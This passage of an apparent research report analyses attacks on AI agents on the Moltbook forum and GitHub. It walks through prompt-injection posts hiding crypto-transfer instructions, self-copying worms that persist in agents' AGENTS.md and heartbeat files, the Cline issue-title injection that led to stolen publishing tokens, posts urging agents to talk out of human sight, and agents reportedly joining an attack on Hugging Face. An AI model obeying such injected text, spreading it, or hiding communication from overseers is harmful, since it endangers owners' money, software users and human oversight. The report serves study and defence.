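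The story was meant to lead other agents to the author's other threads, where the author had added hidden instructions. These began with a tag that made the text look like critical system instructions, followed by a long passage of directions for creating a new skill that would transfer cryptocurrency without the usual request for confirmation. If an agent with access to a wallet followed the instructions, it could send away its owner's money.

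Splitting the attack across posts would make it harder to spot. A filter that examined only the bait post would find a strange story but no command, and the posts with the commands didn't need to attract readers. Zenity Labs doesn't know whether a person or an agent devised the scheme.

Another post used a simpler trick to collect karma. It said it was already popular, and other agents then upvoted it. Some commenters recognized the trap and explained why it worked.

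Agents also warned each other about the cryptocurrency attack. One posted a detailed analysis, another told agents not to process the post's content, and a third pointed out that the attack could spread like a worm. Agents and their owners could report threats to a new community feed, and humans reviewed its findings.

Warnings were fairly common but far from the usual response. Zhang and colleagues classed 7.5% of replies to attacks as defensive and 4.9% as compliant, while 17% treated the attack as an interesting philosophical question. According to Gautam and colleagues' summary, Manik and Wang found that risky posts drew more replies enforcing norms than neutral posts did, although most comments in their sample were neither approving nor critical.

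A warning in the comments may come too late, because an agent that opens the thread will often have read the malicious post first. Agents also have no particular reason to trust the warning, since an attacker could post a false one with instructions for "removing" the threat.

### Attempts and successes

None of these counts measures how often an attack succeeded. 10a Labs says it did not try to measure compromise, and Zenity Labs had not verified whether any agent lost money. The 4.9% figure for compliant replies doesn't measure success either, because an agent can agree with a post without acting on it, and one that obeys may not reply.

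The cryptocurrency attack could work only if an agent fetched the right post, its model followed the instructions, and the agent had access to a wallet. Most of this would happen on the owner's computer, where researchers collecting public posts couldn't see it. Tenable's researcher saw no sign of mass compromise, but was also limited mostly to what appeared on the site.

Riegler and Gautam nevertheless described Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents as a "dormant botnet" that prompt injection could activate. This goes well beyond their evidence, because most of those accounts had never posted, and an account with no running agent cannot follow instructions. To find out whether hostile posts change what working agents do, researchers need experiments in which they control what the agents read and observe what they do next.

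## Experiments on steering agents through posts, and on posts that copy themselves

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes an experiment on Moltbook that used a campaign of posts linking to a website the company's researchers controlled. In less than a week, the site logged more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 "agent endpoints" in more than 70 countries. The page was harmless and recorded only connection details, but Zenity Labs argues that an attacker could have used the same posts to do real damage.

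### A thousand visitors to a harmless link

The researchers struggled mainly to get agents to see the posts. Their first post, which they wrote by hand, received five upvotes, several comments and a few visits to the site. When they published it again, Moltbook suspended the account for 24 hours because it doesn't allow duplicate posts. A reworded version received no votes or comments. Cryptocurrency spam was arriving in the "general" submolt every few seconds, so any new post soon dropped off the list that visiting agents fetched.

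They got around this by registering more accounts and waiting for the first-day posting limits to expire. A program then wrote varied posts from templates and coordinated upvotes from the researchers' own accounts. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from these accounts, and 19 comments from other users.

An endpoint in this experiment is a unique IP address, the number a website receives when a device connects to it. There could be more or fewer agents than endpoints, because several agents on one network can share an address, and one agent can have several addresses over time if its internet provider changes them.

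Zenity Labs says it recorded only agents that followed the links in its posts, so people who visited the public map of the results did not end up on it. This separates visitors by the link they used, but Zenity Labs doesn't describe any test of whether they were agents. People and the crawlers that search engines use to explore the web can also follow links on Moltbook, and Zenity Labs had noticed earlier that search engines were indexing Moltbook's posts. The researchers could have estimated the traffic from people and crawlers by putting a second link in dull posts that gave agents no reason to open it. Agents probably made many of the visits, because the researchers' own test agents opened similar links, but their share is unknown.

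Even a visit by an agent shows only that it opened the link, not that it would have run a command or given away a password. Opening links is a normal part of reading a forum, and an owner who sends an agent to Moltbook might not object to it, in which case the visit isn't prompt injection. The visit would still be useful to an attacker, because the agent reads a page that Moltbook doesn't control and that the attacker can change at any time.

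The experiment's success rate is also unknown, because nobody knows how many agents read the posts and ignored the link. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* reported that researchers Stav Cohen and Joao Donato had manipulated over 1,000 agents. Zenity Labs uses similar words in its results, but in its conclusion it makes the safer claim that it observed "hundreds" of active agents.

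### What worked on agents in the laboratory

The researchers tested which posts worked by saving a real list of new posts from Moltbook and replacing one of them with their own. They made test agents fetch this list from the researchers' server. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. The researchers recorded whether each agent ignored the post, upvoted it, commented on it or opened the link.

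The agents mostly ignored simple prompt injections. They skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam or pushed for engagement. Posts in languages other than English did much worse than those in English. Posts that told a story did well. In one, the author claimed to have audited an "Agent Mesh" and offered to share the findings. Open questions also helped, as did mentions of heartbeats, skills and configuration, perhaps because these words are already in an agent's context.

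Zenity Labs published no numbers for these tests, so it's unclear how large the differences were. The live campaign doesn't show how large they were either, because the researchers added accounts and votes at the same time as they improved the posts.

A test by the developer Lucas Valbuena seems to support the opposite conclusion. He ran OpenClaw through ZeroLeaks, a security tool that tries to extract an agent's hidden instructions and to inject new ones. When OpenClaw used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 91% of the injections succeeded and the extraction rate was 84%, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and Moltbook let attackers walk through the front door*. OpenClaw scored 2 out of 100 with Gemini 3 Pro, 4 with OpenAI's Codex 5.1 Max and 39 with Claude Opus 4.5.

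The 91% is a poor estimate of the chance that a post takes over an agent. It applies to the lowest-scoring of the three models, and The Decoder doesn't report what counted as success or how many injections the tool tried, so it could mean 10 out of 11. An agent that changes its tone when told to has followed an injected instruction but hasn't done its owner much harm. Valbuena's warning is also about people who interact with an agent directly. They can try again after a refusal, while the author of a Moltbook post has only the post's brief appearance in a list.

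The scores suggest that the same software is much easier to attack with some models than with others. This may explain much of the apparent conflict, since Zenity Labs didn't test Gemini.

### How a text gets copied

Zenity Labs also saw other agents publishing variations of its posts and gives three examples. This may have been ordinary imitation, or people may have told their agents to do it. A text can also contain an explicit instruction to copy it. If each new copy leads to further copies without human help, the text behaves like a computer worm.

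Such a text usually contains two instructions. One is to do something for the attacker, such as send out private data. The other is to reproduce the whole text where other agents will read it. For the worm to spread, an agent has to read the text, obey the second instruction and be able to write to other agents. The copy must also keep enough of the original wording to work on the next agent. The attacker doesn't need to do anything after the first copy.

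Researchers first demonstrated self-copying instructions in 2024 with Morris II, an attack on email assistants that look up stored messages and add them to the model's context before writing a reply. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a paper on the security of AI trading systems, explains that each assistant that processed the hostile email leaked data and forwarded the email's instructions to the next assistant. Prompt Infection, another 2024 attack, spread within a single system of cooperating agents, which passed the text to one another in their messages.

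Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentWorm* that Morris II never gained lasting control of an assistant. Its influence ended once the assistant stopped retrieving the hostile email.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its automated system for attacking its own models, had found self-copying injections in June. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that OpenAI had trained the system with the added goal of making a model repeat the injection where others could read it. In the simplest example, a user asked an assistant to answer an email about a training session. A hidden instruction in the email got the assistant to quote the entire message in its reply, so the reply carried the instruction to the next recipient. This would be hard to block with a simple rule because people often quote the emails they answer.

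Another injection, disguised as a system warning, got an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. The model in the email and file tests was a research version based on GPT-5.4-mini, but an attack through the workplace chat service Slack also worked on GPT-5.5. Cross (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that all this happened in simulations and that the examples show one agent making a copy, not a chain of agents. The examples are evidence that this first step in spreading can work on fairly recent models.

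### Worms for OpenClaw agents

Zhang, Wei and colleagues tried to complete the whole cycle on unmodified OpenClaw software. Their worm first gets an agent to add instructions to AGENTS.md, a file of working rules that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. After a restart, the agent carries out the attacker's task and then includes the worm in its replies to other agents in a shared channel. The researchers counted a trial as a success only if all three steps worked.

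The worm could arrive as a link to a web page, as a recommended skill or as plain text in a message. The attacker's task was to collect information about the computer, waste its resources or fetch further instructions from a website. The researchers tested all nine combinations on five models, running 50 trials per combination on each model, or 2,250 in total. They scripted the first infection, installed the hostile skill packages in advance and then let the agents talk. The infected agent had up to three attempts to persuade its target, each up to eight conversation turns long.

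The worm succeeded in 63% of trials. Success rates again varied widely by model, from 84% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 40% for Kimi-K2.5. Skills were the most effective route at 82%, compared with 55% for plain text and 51% for links. The rates for the attacker's three tasks were 69%, 62% and 57%. Zhang, Wei and colleagues conclude that the worm's success doesn't depend on the task, but with 750 trials for each, a gap of 12 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

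The researchers also measured how far the worm spread in 90 chains of up to five agents. Skill packages reached 4.8 agents on average, links reached 4.1, and plain text reached 3.0. Plain text spread less because each model reworded it slightly. An order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a peer, and the instructions became vaguer. Links and skill packages don't get reworded this way because every agent fetches the same file.

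Once the worm was in AGENTS.md, no agent removed it, and it was still there after five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. Blocking shell commands prevented the attacker's task from running, but infected agents continued to pass the worm on. Running an agent's tools in an isolated container stopped the worm completely, because the change to AGENTS.md disappeared with the container.

The 63% figure probably overstates how well a worm would do on a public platform. In the test, an infected agent could hold a long conversation with its target, with no other messages competing for attention and no humans watching. The tests also included no GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

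Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, report a worm that made three hops between different agent programs without being adapted for each. They searched the source code of three such programs for places where an agent can save text that later returns to the model's context. Of the 31 they found, 26 put the text where a message from the user would go. Models followed text in this position more often than text in their standing instructions, although Zha and Wang describe the rates only as "high" and "lower".

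Zha and Wang's worm targets the heartbeat file or its equivalent. In OpenClaw, the scheduled message that tells the model to follow HEARTBEAT.md arrives as if the owner had sent it, so a stranger's post that gets an agent to edit that file could gain some of the owner's authority at the next heartbeat. To counter the fading that weakened plain text in the AgentWorm tests, Zha and Wang used one language model to write candidate texts, a second to summarize and paraphrase them, and a third to judge whether the result would still work. They withheld the names of the programs and most of the measurements while the developers worked on fixes, so outsiders can't yet check how reliable the worm is.

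A third experiment helps explain why an agent might pass on an instruction that it would never have come up with. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, gave agents half-finished work that included a prohibited plan and told them to continue. In 20 scenarios with four model set-ups, the agents took harmful actions in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of tasks with a prohibited plan. The latter rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the same harmful action directly. But the agents received the plan as earlier steps in their own task, so a post from a stranger should have less influence.

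### When copying keeps going

Whether a worm dies out or spreads depends on its reproduction number, *R*, which is the average number of new copies that each copy causes. If *n* agents read each copy, a share *p* of them obey it, and each obedient agent reposts it once, then

*R* = *np*.

If 40 agents read each copy and 2% of them obey it, *R* is 40 × 0.02 = 0.8. Four initial copies then lead to an average of 3.2 more, those lead to 2.56 more, and so on. The average total is 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 copies, including the first four.

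If 3% obey, *R* is 1.2. The four copies lead to about 4.8 more in the first round, 5.76 in the second, and 25 in the tenth. The worm keeps spreading until it runs out of agents that haven't read it or somebody intervenes. If each reader decides independently, a worm that starts with four copies still has about a one in five chance of dying out early. The tipping point is 2.5%, where each copy causes one more on average.

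The number of agents that read a post on Moltbook depends on how long it stays on the list they fetch and how often they fetch it. The site's heartbeat instructions suggested fetching the newest 15 posts. Zenity Labs says in one place that a post stayed among those 15 for less than a minute, and in another that it remained visible in the "new" feed for five to ten minutes. The table covers this range, assuming 1,000 agents that visit at regular intervals but not in sync with one another. Each cell gives the expected number of readers per post and the share of them that would have to obey for *R* to reach 1.

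| Time on the list | Agents visit every four hours | Agents visit every 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4 readers, 24% | 33 readers, 3% |
| 5 minutes | 21 readers, 4.8% | 167 readers, 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 42 readers, 2.4% | 333 readers, 0.3% |

Moltbook shortened the suggested interval from four hours to 30 minutes in February, and a short-lived post could therefore reach up to eight times as many readers. The cryptocurrency spam reduced the readership of hostile posts by pushing them off the list along with everything else. A fast-spreading worm would also fill the list with its own copies, so each copy would be visible for less time.

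A post on the "Hot" list, where the leading posts hardly changed, would reach far more agents. Zenity Labs thinks this low turnover also explains the huge comment counts there, because an agent could comment on the same post at every visit, while a second upvote cancelled its first. Low turnover also made the list hard to enter, and Zenity Labs estimated that a new post would need about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to reach the top ten.

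Reading the same text repeatedly makes an agent more likely to obey, but by less than if each attempt had the same independent chance of success. In the AgentWorm trials, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave in to the first attempt 54% of the time and within three attempts 78% of the time, whereas independent attempts would have given 90%. GLM-5 went from 48% to only 56%, whereas independent attempts would have given 86%. An agent that has resisted once is apparently quite likely to resist again.

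Shared models affect *p* in a similar way, because agents that run the same model tend to be vulnerable to the same text. Suppose a tenth of agents use a model that follows the instructions in a certain post 30% of the time, while all the others ignore them. The average *p* is 3%, so with 40 readers per copy *R* is 1.2 and the post begins to spread, but it cannot spread beyond that tenth. If every agent used the vulnerable model, *R* would be 12. The developer of that model could also stop the spread almost everywhere with one update.

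The value of *p* can also fall as a text spreads. Plain text becomes less effective when agents reword it, so a worm's *R* might start above 1 and then drop below it. Moltbook's ban on duplicates makes this more likely, since an agent that posts an exact copy risks suspension. Zenity Labs avoided the ban by varying its posts around a link. A worm that spread this way could keep its instructions unchanged on the linked page.

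An agent with a worm in its startup file could also send a copy in every reply until its owner notices. If each infected agent sent ten copies, the tipping point in the example would fall from 2.5% to 0.25%. Cleaning up quickly reduces the number of copies. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes the same balance in Kephart and White's model of computer viruses, where an infection persists only if machines make contact often enough compared with how fast they are cured. In networks where a few members have a huge number of contacts, the threshold falls toward zero, so an average of 40 readers could be misleading if a few of the agents that obey have a very large audience.

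Zhang, Wei and colleagues used a model of this kind to project infections among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed that in each cycle, every infected agent meets five others and owners clean up 5% of infections. Even with Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant language model, about 95% of agents end up infected. If owners clean up half of infections per cycle, the figure is still 37%. Both results depend on the high success rates from the laboratory and on the assumed five contacts, a number nobody has measured.

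Nobody has measured *p* for ordinary posts on a live platform either. Even if the success rate of the Zenity Labs campaign were known, it wouldn't give *p*, because opening a link is a much smaller step than reposting an attack.

### No known outbreak on a live platform

There was no known public record of a self-sustaining outbreak on a live platform by early October 2026. According to CBINEWS, OpenAI said it had no sign of self-copying injections outside its training environment, including in real incidents. The closest case on Moltbook is the variations on Zenity Labs' posts, but three examples don't show that each copy caused the next.

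Behavior may have spread between OpenAI's agents in July. About 700 of the agents on the unapproved message board joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful strategies can spread like an epidemic, when one agent comes up with a plan and others adopt it and pass it on. They don't claim that this explains the incident. It isn't known how so many agents found the same board. They may have discovered it independently, or something their tasks had in common may have led them there.

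A large worm made of public posts would be hard to miss on Moltbook because anyone could read its copies. A worm that moved through private messages and hid in agents' startup files could spread much further before anyone outside noticed.

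## Finding out afterwards who wrote a post and whether it was changed

Suppose a post under TideTable's name urges agents to talk where humans can't read their messages, and screenshots of it spread online. Anyone tracing the post has to establish which account posted it, whether a person or a model wrote it, and whether the text now on the site matches what the account sent.

Knowing one of these reveals little about the other two. O'Reilly got Grok to post a Moltbook verification code on X and so gained a verified account called Grok-1, as Field (2026) reported in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*. Moltbook's records would correctly link anything Grok-1 posted to that account, but O'Reilly controlled it. According to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*, a Wired reporter found it easy to pose as a bot with ChatGPT's help. An expert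 could correctly identify a model's wording in such posts and still not know that a person was behind them. Nagli's test edit left the original author's name above words that Nagli had written.

Sometimes even the account is unknown. In Li's data, 174,282 of 447,043 comments have no author name. Li suggests that the platform may have posted them automatically or that somebody was hiding their source. The names may instead be missing because accounts were deleted or Moltbook's API withheld them, which is how Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) explain the posts without authors that they collected for *Let There Be Claws*.

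### The evidence on the viral posts

One of the most famous posts, which Karpathy shared as a screenshot, called for private spaces where agents could talk unobserved. Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review later wrote that the post's author was "a human pretending to be a bot". Business Today called the magazine's article a detailed investigation and put the claim that humans wrote the viral posts in its own headline, but it described no evidence for that claim or the one about this post. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes a passage from the magazine's article that attributes the point to "many people", so the magazine seems to have relied at least partly on what others had found.

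The most specific evidence comes from Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. He looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* quotes his conclusion that two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps and that the third showed "a post that doesn't exist".

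In the first two cases a human had a good motive, but that doesn't show who composed the text. Stewart told Field that humans seemed to have written, or at least directed, some of the viral posts. An owner could have typed the post or told the agent to promote the app. The agent could also have brought up private messaging without being asked, because its owner's files contained so much about it.

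The third case is also less certain than it sounds, because somebody may have forged the screenshot or deleted the post after it was taken. Reason (2026) wrote more cautiously that the post may never have existed. Posts did disappear from Moltbook, or at least from its API's results. Price and colleagues requested the comments on 18,553 posts that supposedly had some and got none for 1,006 of them. They attribute this to deleted posts or temporary failures.

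Other people judged authorship from the content. Li argues that an early post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI was too sophisticated for an "untrained system" and fits careful human writing. Li also sees signs of human involvement in the founding post of Crustafarianism, Moltbook's lobster-themed religion, which announced that "63 Prophet seats remain". This is weak evidence because current language models are very good at both kinds of writing.

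A conspiratorial post doesn't need a human author either. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) explains that models are trained on a great deal of science fiction and many online forums. A request for a private channel is a likely thing for such a model to write on a forum for bots. The training data probably also includes the alarmed press coverage of a 2017 experiment in which Facebook's negotiating chatbots drifted into their own shorthand.

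An outside record can sometimes support what a post says. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes an agent that told a story about the previous year, although OpenClaw had existed only since the end of December. Other agents doubted the story. The agent replied that its owner had posted about the same thing on Reddit, and the blog's author found the comment, which was about eight months old. The agent evidently hadn't invented the story, but its owner could have typed the Moltbook post too.

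Stewart told Huamani that Moltbook probably holds a mixture of human writing, model writing and model writing on topics that a human chose. The third kind is partly human and partly model, so asking which of the two wrote a post is a poor question. O'Reilly suspected that people had scripted some of the viral posts, but he told Field that this was "close to impossible to measure" because Moltbook receives only the finished text. People were very likely involved in several of the famous posts, but it is still unknown who wrote most of them.

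### Judging authorship by the clock

Li tried to get around this problem by ignoring the text and looking at when accounts posted. An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person prompts an agent whenever they feel like it. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their mean:

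CoV = *s* / *m*.

An account that waits 4, 4.2, 3.9 and 4.1 hours between posts has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.03. One that waits 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours has a CoV well above 1. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced, and those in between as mixed.

Li's data covers 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts up to 10 February. Only 9,838 accounts (17.6%) had the five posts the method requires. It classified 15.3% of these accounts as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed.

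The labels depend on the assumption that agents acting alone post regularly, but a heartbeat only makes an agent visit the site, and the agent then decides whether to post. If it posts on a random share *q* of its visits, the CoV is √(1 − *q*). An agent that nobody prompts therefore gets the "autonomous" label only if it posts on more than three quarters of its visits.

Changes to the site can also make a regular agent look irregular. Moltbook's shutdown and its switch to more frequent visits both fell within the period that Li studied. A script that publishes human writing on a timer makes a person's posting look regular. The table applies Li's formula to some simple cases.

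| How the account posts | CoV | Label under Li's method |
|---|---|---|
| An agent posts every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |
| An agent visits every four hours and posts on a random quarter of its visits | 0.87 | Mixed |
| An agent posts every four hours for three days before and three days after a 44-hour shutdown | 1.3 | Human-influenced |
| An agent posts every four hours for five days, then every 30 minutes for five days | 1.2 | Human-influenced |
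| A person writes every post and a script publishes one every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |

Li acknowledges that operators could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling their prompts, but argues that they would lose flexibility. Somebody who wants to pass as an agent might not mind. The shutdown is a bigger problem because it affected every account that was active both before and after it. Li describes removing intervals shorter than a second, to exclude duplicate submissions, but doesn't mention removing intervals that span the shutdown.

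This also weakens Li's main check on the method. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of accounts overall, and takes this as evidence that human-run accounts came back first. But if an account posted before the shutdown and soon after it, the shutdown is one of the gaps between its posts, and that gap may be enough to make its timing irregular. The 36.9% also seems to be left over from the first version of Li's paper, which put the overall share at 36.8%. The later figure is 54.8%, which makes the contrast much smaller.

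The dates are doubtful too. Li says the site was offline until 3 February, but Price and colleagues counted 7,899 posts on 2 February. They found no comments on 1 February, so the site may have come back a day earlier than Li thought. If so, many accounts had already been posting for a day when Li's "first six hours" began.

Li's results changed a lot in five days. The 7 February version classed 26.5% of accounts as autonomous, but the next version classed only 15.3% that way. Li attributes the drop to a longer observation period and to leaving comments out of the calculation. In the first version, irregular accounts were also more likely to have owners with no followers on X (28.5%, against 18.3% for the most regular accounts), and their posts scored higher on signs of human influence such as advertising. Both associations disappeared in the second version. Li concludes that timing, ownership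 and content measure different things. That may be right, but the timing method then has much less independent support. Li also had no set of posts whose true authorship was known.

### Tracing the viral topics to their first authors

Li's most quoted conclusion is that no viral phenomenon began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li examined six phenomena, including talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism and manifestos against humanity, and for each looked up the first account to use certain keywords. Three of these accounts had irregular timing, one was mixed, and two couldn't be classified.

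The conclusion depends on four accounts. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about 51% of the time (0.847⁴ = 0.51), even if human involvement had nothing to do with starting these topics. The first account to use a word like "awareness" also may not be the one whose post went viral.

Li also cites the decline of these topics after the shutdown, supposedly because their human promoters had to reconnect their agents. Manifestos against humanity fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. But forum topics often become less popular anyway. Even references to "my human", which Li attributes to suggestions in Moltbook's own skill file, fell almost fourfold. Price and colleagues found that religious language fell from 14.3% of posts on 29 January to 3.5% on 8 February, while posts about programming competitions became common.

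The two studies found opposite trends in cryptocurrency talk. Li reports that it fell by more than half after the restart, while Price and colleagues found that it rose from 3.6% of posts on 29 January to a peak of 16.3% on 6 February. The studies used different word lists and collected different posts.

Timing is probably more useful for linking accounts to each other. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments in Li's data, nearly all on 5 February. On 877 posts where at least two of these accounts commented, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. This suggests a common operator, although separate programs watching the same list of new posts could also comment close together. Li found that the comments were more varied than usual, which counts somewhat against a single operator. Even if one person ran all four accounts, the timing wouldn't show whether that person wrote the comments,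 used a language model or filled in templates.

### Why detectors of machine text help little

Detectors of machine-written text look for patterns that are more common in a model's writing than in a person's, such as very predictable word choices. They are most useful where people write most of the text. On Moltbook, human posts are the rare ones, so a detector has the same problem as a classifier looking for rare attacks. If people typed 50 of 1,000 posts, a detector that recognizes 90% of human writing and mistakes 5% of machine writing for human would flag 45 human posts and about 48 machine posts as human.

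Many posts are also too short or formulaic to show who or what wrote them. In the ten largest topics that Price and colleagues identified, 836 of 2,659 posts were cryptocurrency commands or identity-verification messages, which would read the same whether they came from a person, a language model or a short script.

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would often fail to show whose idea a post was. If an owner tells an agent to write a manifesto against humanity, the detector would correctly label it machine-written, but readers might take the label as proof that the agent came up with the idea. Readers might also wrongly credit the owner with a post if the agent chose to copy a paragraph from the owner's notes and the detector labeled it human-written. A watermark that the model's developer adds to the text has the same limitation.

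### What survives after somebody changes a post

Whether a post was changed has a definite answer, which anyone can find by comparing it with a trustworthy copy of what the account first sent. The best copy may be on TideTable's own computer, if its software saved the session, although a dishonest owner could alter that record too.

Server logs record requests, usually with the time and the internet address that each came from. Nagli's edit went straight to the database, so the log of Moltbook's ordinary posting system would not include it. A log of database requests could show that someone changed a particular post, and when. But the request carried the publishable key, which every visitor shared, so only the internet address could help identify the sender, and that address might belong to a rented server. Many logs also omit the text that a change replaced, and companies often delete logs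 after a few days or weeks.

A backup contains the text as it was when the backup was made. If Moltbook's operator made one every night, comparing the latest backup with the live database would reveal every post that had changed since. An intruder who could write to the live database might not be able to reach the backups. But if a post appeared in the morning and was changed in the afternoon, the next backup would contain only the altered version.

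Many databases store the time of the last edit beside each post. This helps against careless insiders, but it is almost no help against someone who can write to the whole row, because they can set that time themselves. A developer can make the database fill in the time automatically, which is better, but then the time may also change whenever the post gets a new vote. An intruder may also be able to rewrite the original posting date, which research based on timing depends on.

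Outside archives are stronger evidence because the intruder usually can't change them. They include the Wayback Machine, search engines' stored pages and researchers' own collections. Their value as evidence depends on when they made their copies.

Suppose a researcher's crawler copies a post by TideTable at noon, and at six in the evening the live text is different. If the crawler's copy is accurate, somebody changed the post between noon and six. The comparison doesn't show whether that was an intruder, a Moltbook employee, someone who stole TideTable's key, or TideTable itself.

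Now suppose the change happened at eleven. The crawler copies the altered text at noon, the live post still matches that copy at six, and the comparison shows no change. The same happens if an intruder plants an instruction at two o'clock and restores the original at four, even though every agent that visited in between read the instruction. More frequent copies narrow these gaps, but the gap between publication and the first copy remains unless something, such as a signature or a tamper-evident log, fixes the author's text at the moment of posting.

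### Research on posts from the open database

Many studies of Moltbook use posts from its first four days, when strangers could edit them. One public dataset of about 44,000 posts comes entirely from 27 to 31 January, according to the comparison in *The Moltbook Files* (2026). Posts from before the database was closed may have been altered even if researchers collected them later, because closing it didn't restore the original text.

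Price and colleagues write that nobody can tell from public traces whether a person, an agent or a script ran an account, and they avoid claims about intent. They also warn that their crawler could have missed posts that were made at busy times or quickly deleted, and that Moltbook's API returned no more than 100 comments per post. Li warns that errors may remain because the whole project, which relied heavily on AI tools, took less than three weeks. Li's list of limitations doesn't mention that somebody might have altered the posts.

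Alterations probably had little effect on most findings. Nagli's test is the only confirmed edit, and an intruder would have had to change many posts to affect an average. Rewriting 200 posts would have changed less than 0.1% of Li's collection. Even if every post counted in Simula's first report were false, those posts would make up less than 1% of its later archive.

The argument is weaker for early samples and rare events. If an intruder had planted instructions in 200 existing posts in Riegler and Gautam's early sample, those posts would account for one percentage point of the 2.6% injection rate. Findings about the first post on a topic, or the most popular posts, can depend on a single post. Votes are especially doubtful, since strangers could change those too. Price and colleagues excluded 16 posts without authors, which had more than two million upvotes between them, from their analysis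 of individual accounts. When they also left out the 0.1% of accounts with the most upvotes, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.992 to 0.837.

Missing posts are probably a bigger problem than altered ones. Price and colleagues set out to collect every post up to 8 February and got 20,040. Li's first version, dated a day earlier, already had 91,792. A study based on the smaller collection could get the site's most common topics or busiest accounts wrong even if nobody had altered a post.

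Researchers could look for altered posts by comparing collections made at different times. *MoltNet* (2026) alone cites several public Moltbook datasets, and the posts' identifiers would make them easy to match. If a copy from 30 January differed from one from mid-February, somebody probably edited the post, unless one of the crawlers cut off or reformatted the text. Simula's copies would be particularly useful because its program normally fetched new posts so often that an intruder had little time to change a post before the program first copied it.

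## Coding agents that read public issues and comments

GitHub, the largest host of public software projects, has much of what Moltbook lacked. Writers need an account, the server records which account wrote each text, and readers can usually see if someone has edited it. But anyone with an account can write on most public projects. They can open an issue (a bug report or request with a title and description), comment on other people's issues, or submit a pull request (a proposed change to the code).

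Maintainers, the people who run a project, used to read all its issues and comments themselves. Daelman explains in *PromptPwnd* that many now leave some of the reading to agents because there is too much of it. The agents label new issues, summarize long threads and suggest fixes.

These agents often run in GitHub Actions, a service that starts a temporary computer when something happens in a project and runs a workflow on it. A workflow is a list of steps that the maintainers have written in advance. Microsoft (2026) points out that the service was designed for predictable jobs such as running tests. An agent in a workflow can use the workflow's files, secrets and permissions, and it reads text written by strangers who have none of this access.

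### An issue title at Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that ran Anthropic's Claude on each new issue to sort it and write a first reply. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of what followed, says that the settings let any GitHub user trigger the agent and gave it a shell. The workflow also copied each issue's title into Claude's prompt, among the maintainers' instructions.

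The workflow's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write to issues, but not change the code. However, it shared a cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time, with another workflow that published a test version of Cline every night. Anyone who got the agent to run commands could plant files in the cache for the nightly workflow to load. The nightly workflow held the tokens for publishing Cline, which also worked for regular releases.

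The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this to Cline privately on 1 January 2026. In *Clinejection*, Khan describes three more attempts to reach the company by 7 February, which produced only a ticket number. He had tested the attack on a public copy of Cline's repository (the project's collection of files). Bargury (2026) reports in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* that anyone could see Khan's test issues from 2 January.

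Somebody apparently did on 28 January, when an account called glthub-actions opened issue 8904 in Cline's real repository at 03:51 UTC. The name has a lowercase L where GitHub's own automation account, github-actions, has an i. The issue's title began with a performance complaint, followed by an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

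Both the issue and the account have since disappeared. Bargury recovered the original title from GH Archive, an independent record of public activity on GitHub. GitHub's own edit history was unavailable because deleting an issue also removes its history.

Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly workflow failed several times in a way that Khan recognized as a sign of planted files. He considers the triage agent the most obvious way in but says this is unclear. Bargury is more certain, attributing both the theft of Cline's tokens and the later release to glthub-actions with "high confidence". There is strong evidence that this account attacked the triage agent, but the evidence linking it to the release is more circumstantial because neither researcher has published a record of the theft. Nobody has publicly identified the account's owner. Bargury thinks it was a bug bounty hunter, partly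 because the account had just probed a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug bounty testing.

Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. Cline also tried to replace its tokens, but it deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry for JavaScript packages. The page Cline used to check its work showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one. The next day, an anonymous correspondent told Khan they had working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied on 11 February that it had replaced everything.

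On 17 February, somebody used the old token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It was a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it, so npm accepted the release and listed it under Cline's account. A careful reader could have spotted the lookalike name, but this release carried Cline's real name.

### Eight hours and about 4,000 downloads

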